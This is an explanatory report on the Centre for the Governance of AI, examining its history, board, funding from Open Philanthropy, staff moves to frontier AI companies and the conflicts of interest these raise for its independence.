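# The Centre for the Governance of AI: its ties to AI companies and funders, and its independence

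## What is GovAI, and what would independence mean for it?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit think tank that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced artificial intelligence. It has offices in London and Washington, DC. GovAI says it aims to help decision-makers in government and industry through the arrival of advanced AI by doing research and training people to work in the field.

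GovAI's research covers many subjects. In 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its researchers asked how much AI might raise the risk of a lone attacker starting an epidemic, whether data centres cost less to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States, and how outside reviewers could check that AI companies keep to their own safety policies. GovAI publishes its work mostly as papers and reports. It also writes non-public analysis when officials or other interested parties ask for it, according to its summer 2026 job advert, *Head of US Policy*.

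GovAI's researchers advise companies mainly by commenting on their safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer sets out which AI capabilities would be too dangerous and what it will do when a model nears them. Markus Anderljung, then GovAI's director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI has also sent staff on temporary secondments to the British technology ministry and the OECD, an international economic organisation.

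GovAI's biggest training programme is a three-month fellowship, which receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for a little over 100 places. GovAI also takes on research scholars for one year and research fellows for two, and may renew the fellows' terms. It runs a part-time course for people who already work in US policy.

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30 a year earlier, and its spending almost doubled that year to $11.9 million. By November 2026, its *Team* page listed 60 people, 16 of them research scholars.

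### History

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started the group at Yale University in 2016. It moved to Oxford and in 2018 became a centre inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks to humanity. It left Oxford in 2021. GovAI said at the time that it did so because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind and the university would not let him hold both posts.

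GovAI now says it has been an independent nonprofit since that departure. Until 2024, however, it was legally housed by Effective Ventures, a charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it separated from Effective Ventures by setting up its own American nonprofit, with a British company as a subsidiary, and taking over its own administration.

GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025. GovAI (2026) announced a permanent Washington office in November 2026, about a year after its first fellowship there. Some of its job adverts date the office's launch to 2025, but GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff*, an advert from summer 2026, still listed finding premises among the job's duties, so 2026 seems the better date for the office itself.

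### The companies, the funder and some terms

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Former GovAI staff or fellows have worked at the frontier developers Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory, which makes the Gemini models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models).

GovAI's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

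A conflict of interest is a situation in which a second role, a payment or a relationship could sway someone's judgement. A researcher who holds a job offer from OpenAI has a conflict when assessing OpenAI, even if the assessment is fair. Public bodies often define conflicts more broadly. The UK National Archives' *Conflicts of interest policy*, for example, covers actual, potential and perceived conflicts.

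The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means stepping out of the affected decision. In its written rules, GovAI asks staff and affiliates to recuse themselves when a conflict is moderate or strong. If it is strong, they should also keep their opinions to themselves, since a colleague can influence a decision without voting on it. *Conflicts of interest*, guidance from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, deals with trustees but says the principles for staff are largely the same. The point about staff matters more for a think tank, because trustees rarely choose the wording of a paper.

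Capture occurs when a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the industry it studies or regulates. It happens to a whole organisation over years, and can do so without anyone breaking a rule. Recusal removes one person from one decision, so it is a poor defence against a gradual shift that everyone shares.

### Three meanings of independence

"Is GovAI independent?" sounds like one question. It is at least three, and the answers can differ.

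Legal independence depends on who controls the board, because a nonprofit's board can overrule or replace its director. Under the fiscal sponsorship, the trustees of Effective Ventures had final authority over GovAI, and GovAI's own advisory board could only make recommendations. The advisory board became a board of directors in 2024. GovAI now lists four directors: Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge; and Helen Toner, interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. It does not list any of them as an employee of a frontier developer or of Coefficient Giving. GovAI was therefore not quite legally independent from 2021 to 2024, but has been since.

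Financial independence depends on whether any donor could close the organisation by withdrawing its money. That power can matter even if the donor never threatens to use it, because staff who know that one grant pays most of their salaries can work out what would happen without it. While Effective Ventures still housed it, GovAI wrote that it did not accept donations from for-profit organisations and that most of its money so far had come from Open Philanthropy. On those terms, no AI company could close GovAI by cancelling a donation, but Open Philanthropy might be able to.

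Intellectual independence, meaning that GovAI would reach the same conclusions without its ties, is the hardest kind to establish and the one that should matter most to readers of its papers. It cannot be tested directly, because that would require comparing GovAI's papers with those of an otherwise identical institute whose founder never went to DeepMind and whose money came from elsewhere, and no such institute exists.

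People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join a think tank about AI, fund one, or work at a company that builds AI. So if GovAI and the companies agree on something, we can't tell from the agreement alone whether their ties produced it or an earlier shared belief produced both the agreement and the ties.

An institute can also have one of the three kinds of independence without the others. It might have an independent board and a hundred small donors, but recruit everyone from two companies and think as they do. Another institute might depend on a single grant and still publish work its funder hates, because the funder tolerates it or the director insists. Board lists and accounts are therefore evidence about intellectual independence, but they aren't enough to establish it or rule it out.

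### How ties could bend research without an order

Nobody has to telephone GovAI and demand a softer paper for a tie to have an effect. There are at least four quieter routes.

One is the choice of topics. A think tank can write only a small share of the papers it might, and those can all be sound even if it never starts the awkward ones. In 2021, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement concerned with doing the most good, argued that having a DeepMind employee as co-leader gave GovAI a severe conflict of interest in anything it did, "or avoids doing", about the regulation of AI companies. Anderljung replied for GovAI that it would continue to research regulation and that people with clear conflicts would recuse themselves. This addresses the work GovAI does better than the work it avoids, because nobody can recuse themselves from a decision about a paper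 that was never proposed.

Hiring influences an institute's work before any research begins. When one applicant in 200 gets a fellowship, the selectors' values, conscious or not, have a large effect on who enters the field. Suppose they prefer people who believe that patient advice to companies does more good than public attack. They may be right, but an institute that hires this way for ten years will contain few people inclined to attack. Because each of its researchers can then write with complete sincerity, an outsider who looks for self-censorship will find none.

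Fear is a more familiar threat to independence. GovAI comments on companies' safety frameworks, and a company that dislikes a paper can stop sending drafts or answering questions. Researchers may also fear for their careers. Fellows stay three months, scholars a year, and research fellows have two-year contracts, so a good part of GovAI's research staff will be looking for work fairly soon, and frontier developers are among the employers that hire them. An author in that position may choose the milder of two accurate sentences without being a coward. Ministries, other think tanks and funders hire from the same pool, so they can exert the same pressure.

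Shared assumptions are the hardest to police because they involve no conflict of interest, so there is nobody to recuse. People who trained together, read one another's drafts and meet at the same workshops come to treat certain things as settled. GovAI's mission is about navigating a transition to advanced AI, which presupposes that the transition is coming. That may well be a good forecast, but frontier developers have also built their businesses on it, and someone who thinks governments should prevent the transition would start from a different question.

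### What the same ties could add

One argument for ties to AI companies is that much of what matters about frontier AI happens inside a few of them. An outsider can read a company's safety framework but usually can't see how long the dangerous-capability tests take, who may halt a release, or which clause the company's own engineers consider unworkable. Someone who works there, or did until recently, may know all of this, and a recommendation that ignores it can be useless no matter how independent its author is.

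The other benefit is attention from decision-makers, which matters a lot if the purpose of research is to change what they do. Companies and ministries get far more advice than they can read, and a safety team is more likely to open a draft from a former colleague than one from a stranger.

Both benefits have drawbacks, which arise through the routes above, and the same conversation can both inform a researcher and bias them. Insiders choose which facts to share, and may share them in confidence, so the researcher can't show readers the evidence. An adviser who wants to keep being heard also has a reason to recommend things that the listener is already close to accepting.

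### An invented ranking

Suppose GovAI considered ranking the safety frameworks of two fictional companies, Alder and Birch. This would be close to its actual work. GovAI reports that in 2024 its researchers designed a rubric for assessing companies' safety frameworks, and Anderljung used a ranking of AI laboratories by responsibility as his example of when someone should step aside.

Ties to a company can affect the choice of topic before any work begins. A researcher might reasonably decide that a guide to writing good frameworks would help more than a ranking of existing ones, and the guide would also upset fewer people. If the ranking goes ahead, the job will tend to go to whoever knows such frameworks best, and that person may have helped Alder write one. GovAI may even have commented privately on Alder's draft, in which case it would be grading a policy that contains its own suggestions.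 Ties can also affect the wording. An author whose one-year post ends in June, and who knows that Alder is hiring, may write that the company "could strengthen" its outside checks when it would be more accurate to write that it "has almost none".

Shared assumptions affect the ranking through the way scores are calculated. For example, the ranking might give each company one score out of ten for how clearly it defines its danger thresholds and another out of ten for how much power outside reviewers have.

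| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Clear thresholds | 9 | 5 |
| Outside checks | 2 | 8 |
| Total if thresholds count for 70% | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Total if both count equally | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Equal weights, with Birch's outside checks corrected to 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Alder wins if thresholds get 70% of the total weight, but Birch wins with equal weights. If everyone the author talks to has spent three years working on thresholds, 70% will seem like common sense, and Alder will come first even though nobody meant to favour it.

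Ties to a company can also make the ranking more accurate. Suppose the author goes back to equal weights, which puts Birch ahead. A friend at Birch then explains that the outside reviewers see each model only a week before release and can't delay it, so the author cuts Birch's score for outside checks from 8 to 4. Alder comes first again. An author without a friend at Birch would have wrongly ranked Birch first.

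A reader who sees only the final order, Alder and then Birch, can't tell whether the ranking is biased or well informed. If the scores, the weights and the reason for the correction were published, the reader could at least redo the sum and dispute the 70%. Nobody outside could do that if the ranking went to a ministry as a private memo.

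## How has the founder's job at Google DeepMind affected who runs GovAI?

Allan Dafoe moved to DeepMind in 2021. As a result, GovAI lost its place at Oxford, and Ben Garfinkel, who had been Dafoe's colleague at Yale, took charge. Dafoe kept a formal role at GovAI for about three more years and chaired its advisory board for part of that time. He left the board in 2024 and is now one of more than 20 outside affiliates.

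### The break with Oxford

Dafoe had joined the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 to set up its AI governance programme, which became the institute's largest team. When he had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, GovAI risked losing its standing as an Oxford research centre as well as its director. GovAI explained when it announced the change that this standing depended on Dafoe having a dual appointment, which the university would not allow.

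GovAI did not say why Oxford refused. The university may have worried about conflicts of interest, but universities also turn down dual appointments for other reasons, such as workload. As a nonprofit outside Oxford, GovAI could keep a DeepMind employee among its leaders, which it could not do at the university.

GovAI had already considered becoming a nonprofit. It expected the change to bring less administration and more room for new activities, and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. It became a nonprofit in June 2021, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

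Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute for most of its life, gave a different reason for the departure in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He wrote that GovAI left to escape the bureaucracy of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. Even before the freeze, simple tasks could take a very long time, and getting one small grant into the institute's account had required an administrator to read and write 308 emails.

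The two accounts are compatible, since the bureaucracy made leaving look attractive and Dafoe's job explains the timing. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the institute's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. If GovAI had stayed, it would probably have shrunk under the freeze or had to leave later in a hurry.

In the short history on its website, GovAI now says it left the university to become an independent nonprofit, and does not mention DeepMind. This reverses the 2021 announcement, in which GovAI became a nonprofit in response to Oxford's refusal. A short history has to leave things out, but these facts matter for judging GovAI's independence.

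### Why Dafoe went

Dafoe explained his decision in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, released in February 2025. In 2021 he was already informally advising Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Shane Legg, a co-founder. He thought he could do more from inside the company, where he would better understand the decisions it faced and could advise many more of the people who made them.

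Dafoe also argued more generally that, at decisive moments in history, a lot depends on what a few people know and on their character. He therefore thinks it is worth advising the people likely to be involved and strengthening those with the right character. He praised Hassabis and Legg for their wisdom and their concern about safety.

Dafoe was speaking more than three years after the event, and Hassabis and Legg run the company that employs him, so his praise is weak evidence about them. His argument about access is more persuasive. As an informal adviser to the chief executive, he had about as much access as any outsider can hope for, and he still thought it wasn't enough. This supports the claim that people inside AI companies know important things that outsiders miss. That belief is slightly awkward for GovAI's founder, since GovAI advises companies from outside.

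Dafoe's argument about character raises a problem that would remain even if DeepMind paid him nothing. Conflict-of-interest rules work well for salaries and shares, but poorly for a sincere belief that the world will go better if one company's leaders have more influence. If Dafoe resigned from DeepMind and no longer had a financial stake, but still held that belief, he would be a poor choice to judge a ranking of AI companies.

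### The objection on the forum

GovAI wrote in its 2021 announcement that Dafoe would continue as a co-leader. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to this plan. The commenter quoted questions from GovAI's research agenda about when the state should get involved in AI development and what legal tools it had to close or control AI companies, then asked how having a DeepMind employee as co-leader would influence this part of the agenda.

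The question was fair because some of the possible answers would be very expensive for Dafoe's employer. In support, the commenter claimed that regulation can move the share price of Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, and that Alphabet has a legal duty to try to maximise that price.

The commenter crossed out the word "legally" 90 minutes after posting. On 13 January 2022 the commenter withdrew the whole claim as "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong", after looking into who controls Alphabet and what its directors owe to shareholders. The commenter roughly estimated that Google's two founders held at most about 27% of the votes, which would give them a good deal of protection from other shareholders. But Alphabet also required its senior vice presidents to own at least $6 million of its stock, so that their interests would match those of shareholders.

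The retraction barely weakens the objection, because Dafoe's conflict of interest came from working for a company that regulation would affect. He had that conflict whether Alphabet must maximise its share price, chooses to, or mostly does what its founders want.

Markus Anderljung began his reply by saying that most of GovAI's work so far had been foundational, although it had recently started to give policymakers more concrete advice. He wrote that its policy work had been cautious and had seldom argued for more or less regulation or praised particular actors.

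Anderljung said that GovAI had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, and invited suggestions. The measures would probably include recusal for people with clear conflicts and a board on which no single sector, whether industry, policy or academia, held a majority. GovAI also hoped to name other leaders alongside Dafoe. He expected most of GovAI's collaborators to work elsewhere and not to have a close line manager at GovAI.

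The reply was candid, but it showed that GovAI had announced a leader with two roles before it had rules for that arrangement. It also did not answer the commenter's main question, which was how GovAI would keep Dafoe's job from influencing its work on regulation.

Recusal is a poor solution when a leader has the conflict of interest. Almost any serious rule for frontier developers would affect DeepMind, so Dafoe could hardly have led an institute for the governance of AI while recusing himself from every decision about such rules. If he had recused himself only when a paper named DeepMind, he would still have helped decide whether GovAI should spend its next year studying, say, the licensing of AI companies or something less threatening to them.

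GovAI's habit of not judging particular companies could be evidence for or against its independence. The habit gives it fewer chances to favour one company, but it is also what we would expect if GovAI were anxious not to upset any of them. The habit began before Dafoe's job at DeepMind, so the job can't have caused it, though he was advising Hassabis and Legg before he joined.

After GovAI wrote its conflict rules, Anderljung returned to the thread and asked what the commenter thought of them. The commenter welcomed GovAI's openness about its funders and asked it to permanently rule out taking money from companies, because even the prospect of a future donation could sway an institute. By then, GovAI had changed its plans for Dafoe.

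### From co-leader to affiliate

When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, it no longer described Dafoe as a co-leader. Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale research group from which GovAI grew, led the organisation as acting director. Dafoe became president, advising GovAI and working with its researchers on some projects. GovAI did not explain why it had dropped the earlier plan, and it is unclear whether the objection on the forum influenced the decision.

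Dafoe also joined a new advisory board, which he later chaired. On its conflicts of interest page, GovAI disclosed his job at DeepMind, acknowledged that dual roles like his needed care, and said that Garfinkel made the final decisions.

The role of chair was not purely honorary, because GovAI had committed to following the advisory board's recommendations even though they were not binding. Dafoe held that role while working at DeepMind. The recusal rules applied to him, and he may have followed them scrupulously, but GovAI's annual reports for 2021 and 2024 list no recusals, so an outsider can't tell how often he recused himself.

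GovAI reported that Dafoe left its advisory board in 2024, when that board became a board of directors. His departure ended his formal power at GovAI just as the board was acquiring legal control, and GovAI has not listed him as a director since.

Several outside biographies of Dafoe are out of date about his role at GovAI. The Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe* both describe him as a board member. *Allan Dafoe* from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies risks to humanity, describes him as president. GovAI's own *Allan Dafoe* should settle the matter, and it lists him as an affiliate and former director, meaning the former head of the organisation. The outside profiles also give his old job titles at DeepMind, which suggests that nobody has updated them for some time. GovAI has also been slow to update its website, where the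 page that names him as chair was still online in May 2026.

Dafoe's departure from the board mattered because his work had come to overlap with GovAI's. His team at DeepMind studies dangerous capabilities, and he told 80,000 Hours that this work led to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. GovAI comments on companies' safety frameworks and has designed a rubric for grading them. If Dafoe had stayed on the board, he would have helped oversee an institute that might grade his own team's policy.

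Dafoe could still have influence without a board seat. Garfinkel and Anderljung both worked with him for years, and he could simply call them. A list of directors can't show how often that happens or whether it changes anything. Any influence has probably weakened as GovAI has grown, though. GovAI had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, so most of the 60 people now on its *Team* page joined when Garfinkel was already in charge. The page lists Dafoe among the affiliates, as DeepMind's senior director of frontier strategy and governance.

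### The rest of the board

Like Dafoe, three other members of the advisory board had ties to an AI company or a funder. Ajeya Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were directors of OpenAI until November 2023. Only the philosopher Toby Ord, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, had neither kind of tie.

| | Relevant position | Advisory board, 2021 | Directors, early 2025 | Directors, November 2026 |
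|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | DeepMind employee | Yes | No | No |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy employee | Yes | No | No |
| Helen Toner | OpenAI director until November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | OpenAI director until November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toby Ord | Oxford researcher | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jeffrey Ding | Professor at George Washington University | No | Yes | Yes |
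| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Programme director at Cambridge | No | Yes | Yes |

Anderljung had written that GovAI was aiming for a board without an industry majority. GovAI met that aim if members are counted by their main jobs, because Toner worked at a think tank, Ord was an academic and Cotra worked in philanthropy. But while Toner and McCauley were at OpenAI, three of the five advisers had a formal role at a frontier developer. Counting only main jobs leaves out second roles, which create most conflicts of interest.

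Cotra left at the same time as Dafoe. Having a funder's employee on an advisory board isn't sinister, and it can help the funder see how an institute spends its money. But it also means that one of the funder's employees helps to steer the institute while others decide whether to keep paying for it. Open Philanthropy's money was important to GovAI that year. GovAI wrote in its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) that it was about to secure a commitment that would cover most of its expenses for two years.

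Dafoe and Cotra's departure removed two obvious conflicts of interest from the board. GovAI thanked them for three years of service but gave no reason for their leaving. It may have wanted to remove the conflicts before the board gained legal power, or the two, who were both busy, may have decided that three years was enough.

To fill the gaps, GovAI vetted dozens of candidates and invited Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh to join the board. Ding had been a GovAI affiliate and had written papers with Dafoe, including a 2021 article on which technologies count as strategic assets. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been an administrator at the Future of Humanity Institute, as Sandberg recalled, before becoming the first executive director of its sister centre at Cambridge. Their appointment made the board more independent of the companies but did much less to bring in people with different assumptions, because both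 had spent years in the circle GovAI came from.

Ord was still a director in early 2026, when GovAI published its report for 2025, but in November he was no longer listed as one. At the start of the year he also sat on the three-person board of GovAI's British company with Anderljung and Paul Harding, who were both GovAI employees. The American nonprofit controls the British company, which makes the staff majority on the British board less important.

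Ord's exit left four directors, so former directors of OpenAI now make up half of GovAI's board.

### What a past seat at OpenAI means

While Toner and McCauley sat on OpenAI's board, their tie to the company was much like Dafoe's to DeepMind. They were not employees, but directors owe loyalty and confidentiality to the organisation they serve. LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff*, an entry in a public database of powerful people's connections, lists Toner's two board roles together. Open Philanthropy had also once held a seat on OpenAI's board. GovAI was on friendly enough terms with OpenAI to announce a seminar with its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the GovAI report for 2021.

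In November 2023, Toner and McCauley voted with two other OpenAI directors to remove Altman. He returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

Since then, Toner and McCauley's past board seats have been more a source of useful knowledge for GovAI than a worrying tie. In 2024, for example, GovAI researchers looked at whether frontier developers should have internal auditors to give their boards a better view of the risks the company was taking. Toner and McCauley are among the very few people outside the companies who know what a board of that kind gets to see and what happens when it tries to overrule a chief executive. Some of what they know is presumably confidential, which limits what they can share.

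The vote is also good evidence that neither of them defers to OpenAI's management. GovAI kept both on its board afterwards, even though it hopes to advise frontier developers. An institute desperate for OpenAI's goodwill might have removed them.

None of this is much evidence of how Toner and McCauley would treat Google DeepMind or Anthropic, since a person can fall out with one company and still share the industry's general outlook. They probably joined OpenAI's board because they thought outsiders could steer an AI company by taking a place inside it, which is close to Dafoe's reason for going to DeepMind, though they have since seen the limits of that idea first-hand.

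Their history with OpenAI is a conflict of interest, and it could also bias them against the company. Someone who voted to remove Altman might judge his company too harshly, or too leniently to avoid seeming harsh. If a dispute about a GovAI paper on OpenAI ever reached the board, both should probably recuse themselves, which would leave Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh to settle it.

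## Who has moved between GovAI and the AI companies?

At least seven people, including Allan Dafoe, worked at GovAI as staff or visiting researchers and later took jobs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Some GovAI fellows have also gone to these companies, while other staff and trainees have gone to ministries, think tanks and universities. GovAI's annual reports do not give the share who go to companies, so it is hard to tell how typical these moves are.

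### Staff who joined AI companies

Jade Leung, who helped to found GovAI, is the best-known case after Dafoe. She was its head of research and partnerships for almost three years before joining OpenAI in 2021 as a governance and policy adviser, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to prime minister* (2025). GovAI's report for 2020 mentions her departure, which fits those dates. She later became OpenAI's governance lead.

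Leung then left the industry and, in October 2023, joined the British government body now called the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. She joined as chief technology officer, according to Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, and also became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her promotion that September, along with a second role as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. A count of GovAI's alumni would therefore have listed her under industry in 2022 but under government by 2024.

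Cullen O'Keefe gave a talk for the GovAI team in 2019, and by the end of 2020 he was working at OpenAI while remaining a GovAI affiliate. He is now director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank.

Toby Shevlane joined GovAI as a researcher in 2019 and later worked at DeepMind. He has since co-founded and now runs Mantic, an AI forecasting company. Joslyn Barnhart, a political scientist, was a visiting senior research fellow at GovAI in 2020. By August 2025 she was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

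At least two GovAI staff members have left for Anthropic. Anne le Roux helped set up GovAI as a nonprofit in 2021 and was its head of operations, then its head of partnerships. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) records that she left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Emma Bluemke managed GovAI's research for about two years and built its fellowship from a loosely organised group of four. She left around the start of 2024 to build new programmes at Anthropic.

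GovAI wrote warmly about both departures. It says its mission includes placing trained people in important institutions, including companies. So it can regard the departures as a success, whereas a regulator might be embarrassed to lose two managers to a company it oversees.

Le Roux worked on operations and partnerships at GovAI, so she would have had few chances to soften a paper even if she had hoped for a job at Anthropic. Bluemke had more influence over research. She co-wrote a 2023 survey of experts with six others, on 50 things AI companies might do to manage risks, and ran a programme that gave fellows career advice. GovAI did not say when either of them began talking to Anthropic. Without those dates, it is impossible to know which of their work the prospect of a job there could have affected.

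### Staff who went elsewhere

The same annual report lists one other notable departure, Lennart Heim's. He joined as a fellow with little experience, became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, and within about two years was advising policymakers on the computing power used to train AI. He left to lead a team at RAND, a large American think tank, and remained an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

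Two of those three people left for Anthropic, but three departures are too few to support a general claim. By contrast, among GovAI's first group of research scholars, one went on to lead a team at Demos, a British think tank, one (apparently Heim) went to RAND, and one founded an organisation for talks between American and Chinese researchers.

More recent departures are harder to trace. GovAI's team page listed ten research scholars in August 2025. By November 2026, one of them, Matthew van der Merwe, had become a research fellow, and the other nine had left the staff. The newer page lists a current job for only one of the nine, Amelia Michael, who researches robotics policy at the Center for Technology and Statecraft.

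GovAI does say what some of the more senior people who left did next. Hamish Hobbs became director of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Stephen Clare became lead writer of the next International AI Safety Report. Luca Righetti, who had led GovAI's work on threats from AI, planned to move to more hands-on biosecurity work. None of these jobs is at an AI company, but the page leaves out eight of the nine scholars, so it isn't good evidence that the flow to companies has stopped.

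GovAI's list of affiliates gives everyone's current job. In November 2026, four of the 26 people on it (about 15%) worked at Google DeepMind, and none worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. That percentage is misleading in several ways.

Two of the four were not GovAI staff who left for a company. William Isaac was already at DeepMind when he spoke at a GovAI event in 2019, and by 2020 Andrew Trask had both a DeepMind job and a GovAI affiliation. The list also omits le Roux and Bluemke, which helps to explain why it shows nobody at Anthropic.

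The list also leaves out past jobs. GovAI now describes Tantum Collins only as chief executive of Inherent, but the 2025 version said he had worked at DeepMind and the White House. Collins, Leung, O'Keefe and Shevlane used to work for frontier developers, and four other affiliates do now. In total, at least eight of the 26 affiliates (31%) have worked for a frontier developer, twice the share who currently do.

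### Where fellows and research scholars go

GovAI trains far more people than it employs, so its fellows and scholars should give a better idea of the proportions. Its annual reports list some of the places they have gone.

| Period | Frontier developers | Other industry | Government | Think tanks and other nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2024 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | None named | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Now Institute, RAND, Demos |
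| 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Model Forum | UK technology ministry, EU AI Office, US Department of Commerce | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety, Demos |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft | UK AI Security Institute, US Senate | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law & AI, Safe AI Forum, Centre for Long-Term Resilience |

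The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that several AI companies founded. Google DeepMind is the only employer listed in all three periods. Frontier developers account for five of the 25 entries, but the share of alumni who joined them can't be calculated from the list, because each entry could stand for one person or several. GovAI also presumably chose these examples to impress donors and applicants. Still, the list is varied, and it includes the AI Now Institute, one of the AI industry's sharper critics.

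GovAI reported in early 2026 that about 60% of its fellowship alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields. The 60% includes people in government and at companies, and would probably include a former fellow on Google DeepMind's policy team. The other 40% may also include company employees, such as a former fellow doing technical safety research at Anthropic, because GovAI counts broader AI safety work as another field.

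The 60% figure also does not cover the 2025 fellows, none of whom had been out of the programme for a year when GovAI wrote the report. There were 81 of them, more than twice as many as the year before. (The director's note in the same report gives 74, but 81 matches GovAI's stated growth rate.) If the larger intake has changed where fellows end up, the figure would not show it yet.

GovAI may already have the data to calculate what share of its alumni went to AI companies. By early 2026 it had built its first comprehensive database of what alumni did after its programmes, which it planned to use to improve recruitment, selection and career support. The report that announced the database does not break alumni down by employer. Even a count by sector would be more informative than the lists of names, and it would not have to identify anyone.

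GovAI alumni founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations for frontier developers, along with simulated environments in which AI models can practise tasks. A count of alumni by employer would miss this tie, because it would list the founders as working for a start-up even though their business depends on selling to frontier developers. GovAI holds the company up as an example in its job adverts. It now offers a one-year salaried post for people starting new organisations, including for-profit ones, with $150,000 in seed money from partner funders.

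### People who came the other way

GovAI says less about where its staff came from. Its report for 2025 names 11 new research scholars without giving their previous employers. *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, an advert for GovAI's Washington programme, says that GovAI's "alumni, affiliates, and staff" have experience at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It does not separate people who worked at a company before GovAI from people who left GovAI for one, so it does not show how many moved in each direction.

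The biographies of three GovAI leaders mention no earlier job at a frontier AI developer or Open Philanthropy. In its report for 2024, GovAI described Ben Garfinkel's background as academic. Georg Arndt, the chief of staff, had worked for an economic consultancy and the Future of Humanity Institute, and Markus Anderljung had been a consultant at EY Sweden.

People at AI companies have more often joined GovAI's network without leaving their jobs. In 2020, GovAI's 21 affiliates and collaborators included at least two OpenAI employees (O'Keefe and Miles Brundage), at least two DeepMind employees (Collins and Trask), and at least three people from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, including Helen Toner. Company employees made up roughly a fifth of the network then, compared with 15% of the affiliates now. The two lists may define the network differently, but there is no sign in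 them that company employees have come to dominate it as the companies have grown.

GovAI also has personal links to funders besides Ajeya Cotra's former place on the advisory board. Michael Aird, an affiliate, was head of talent at RAND in 2025 and now directs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which has funded GovAI. Fellows who want to do something other than research can work on projects proposed by outside organisations, including Longview and Coefficient Giving. A fellow may therefore spend three months on a project for one of GovAI's funders. GovAI's examples of organisations that have proposed projects include no frontier developers.

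### What a move can and cannot show

When a GovAI researcher joins Anthropic, critics may suspect that the hope of a job there had softened the researcher's papers, and supporters may expect the researcher to bring GovAI's ideas into the company. Both could be right about the same person, since the papers were written before the move and any influence inside the company would come after it.

A third possibility is that the job had no effect on the research, and that the researcher wrote mildly about Anthropic and wanted to work there because they already thought well of it.

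The later careers of the people who proposed the Windfall Clause are a small piece of evidence against the critic, since asking AI companies to give away vast sums evidently did not stop the companies from hiring some of them. O'Keefe, Leung, Dafoe, Garfinkel, Peter Cihon and Carrick Flynn presented the proposal at a conference in February 2020. Under it, AI developers would promise in advance to share much of their profits if they ever captured an extremely large part of the world economy. By the end of 2021, two of the six had joined OpenAI, one had joined DeepMind, and Cihon had joined GitHub, a software company that Microsoft owns.

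This shouldn't reassure us much, though. The promise would be voluntary and would cost a company nothing unless it became extremely rich, so a company could agree to it and get good publicity. It would be more reassuring if companies had hired researchers who called for a law that would delay the companies' next products, but even that would be evidence only about the people they hired.

To find out whether hoping for a job at an AI company makes researchers less critical, we would need to know when each one first applied to a company or heard from a recruiter, then compare drafts from before and after that date. If someone's recommendations became weaker afterward, ambition would be a plausible explanation, because a researcher who had always thought well of the company should write in much the same way throughout.

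It would also help to compare papers by researchers who later joined companies with papers by those who later joined governments or think tanks. Reviewers could rate how demanding each paper's recommendations were, without knowing the authors' names or later jobs. The papers would have to be on similar subjects, because a study of data centre costs will look less demanding than one on licensing AI companies.

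The supporter's claim needs different evidence. We would need to take a specific GovAI proposal, such as a new kind of outside review, and check whether companies that hired people from GovAI then adopted it sooner than similar companies that hired none. Even then, a company might have hired from GovAI because it had already decided to adopt the idea. Internal drafts and meeting notes could show who suggested it first, but companies rarely publish those.

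Seven people at three companies are too few for a convincing statistical comparison, even with perfect records. The fellowship is a more promising sample, since GovAI hosted 141 fellows from 2023 to 2025. If only 5% of them went to frontier developers, a job there would be a minor prospect for the typical fellow, but if 40% did, almost every fellow would have to consider the possibility.

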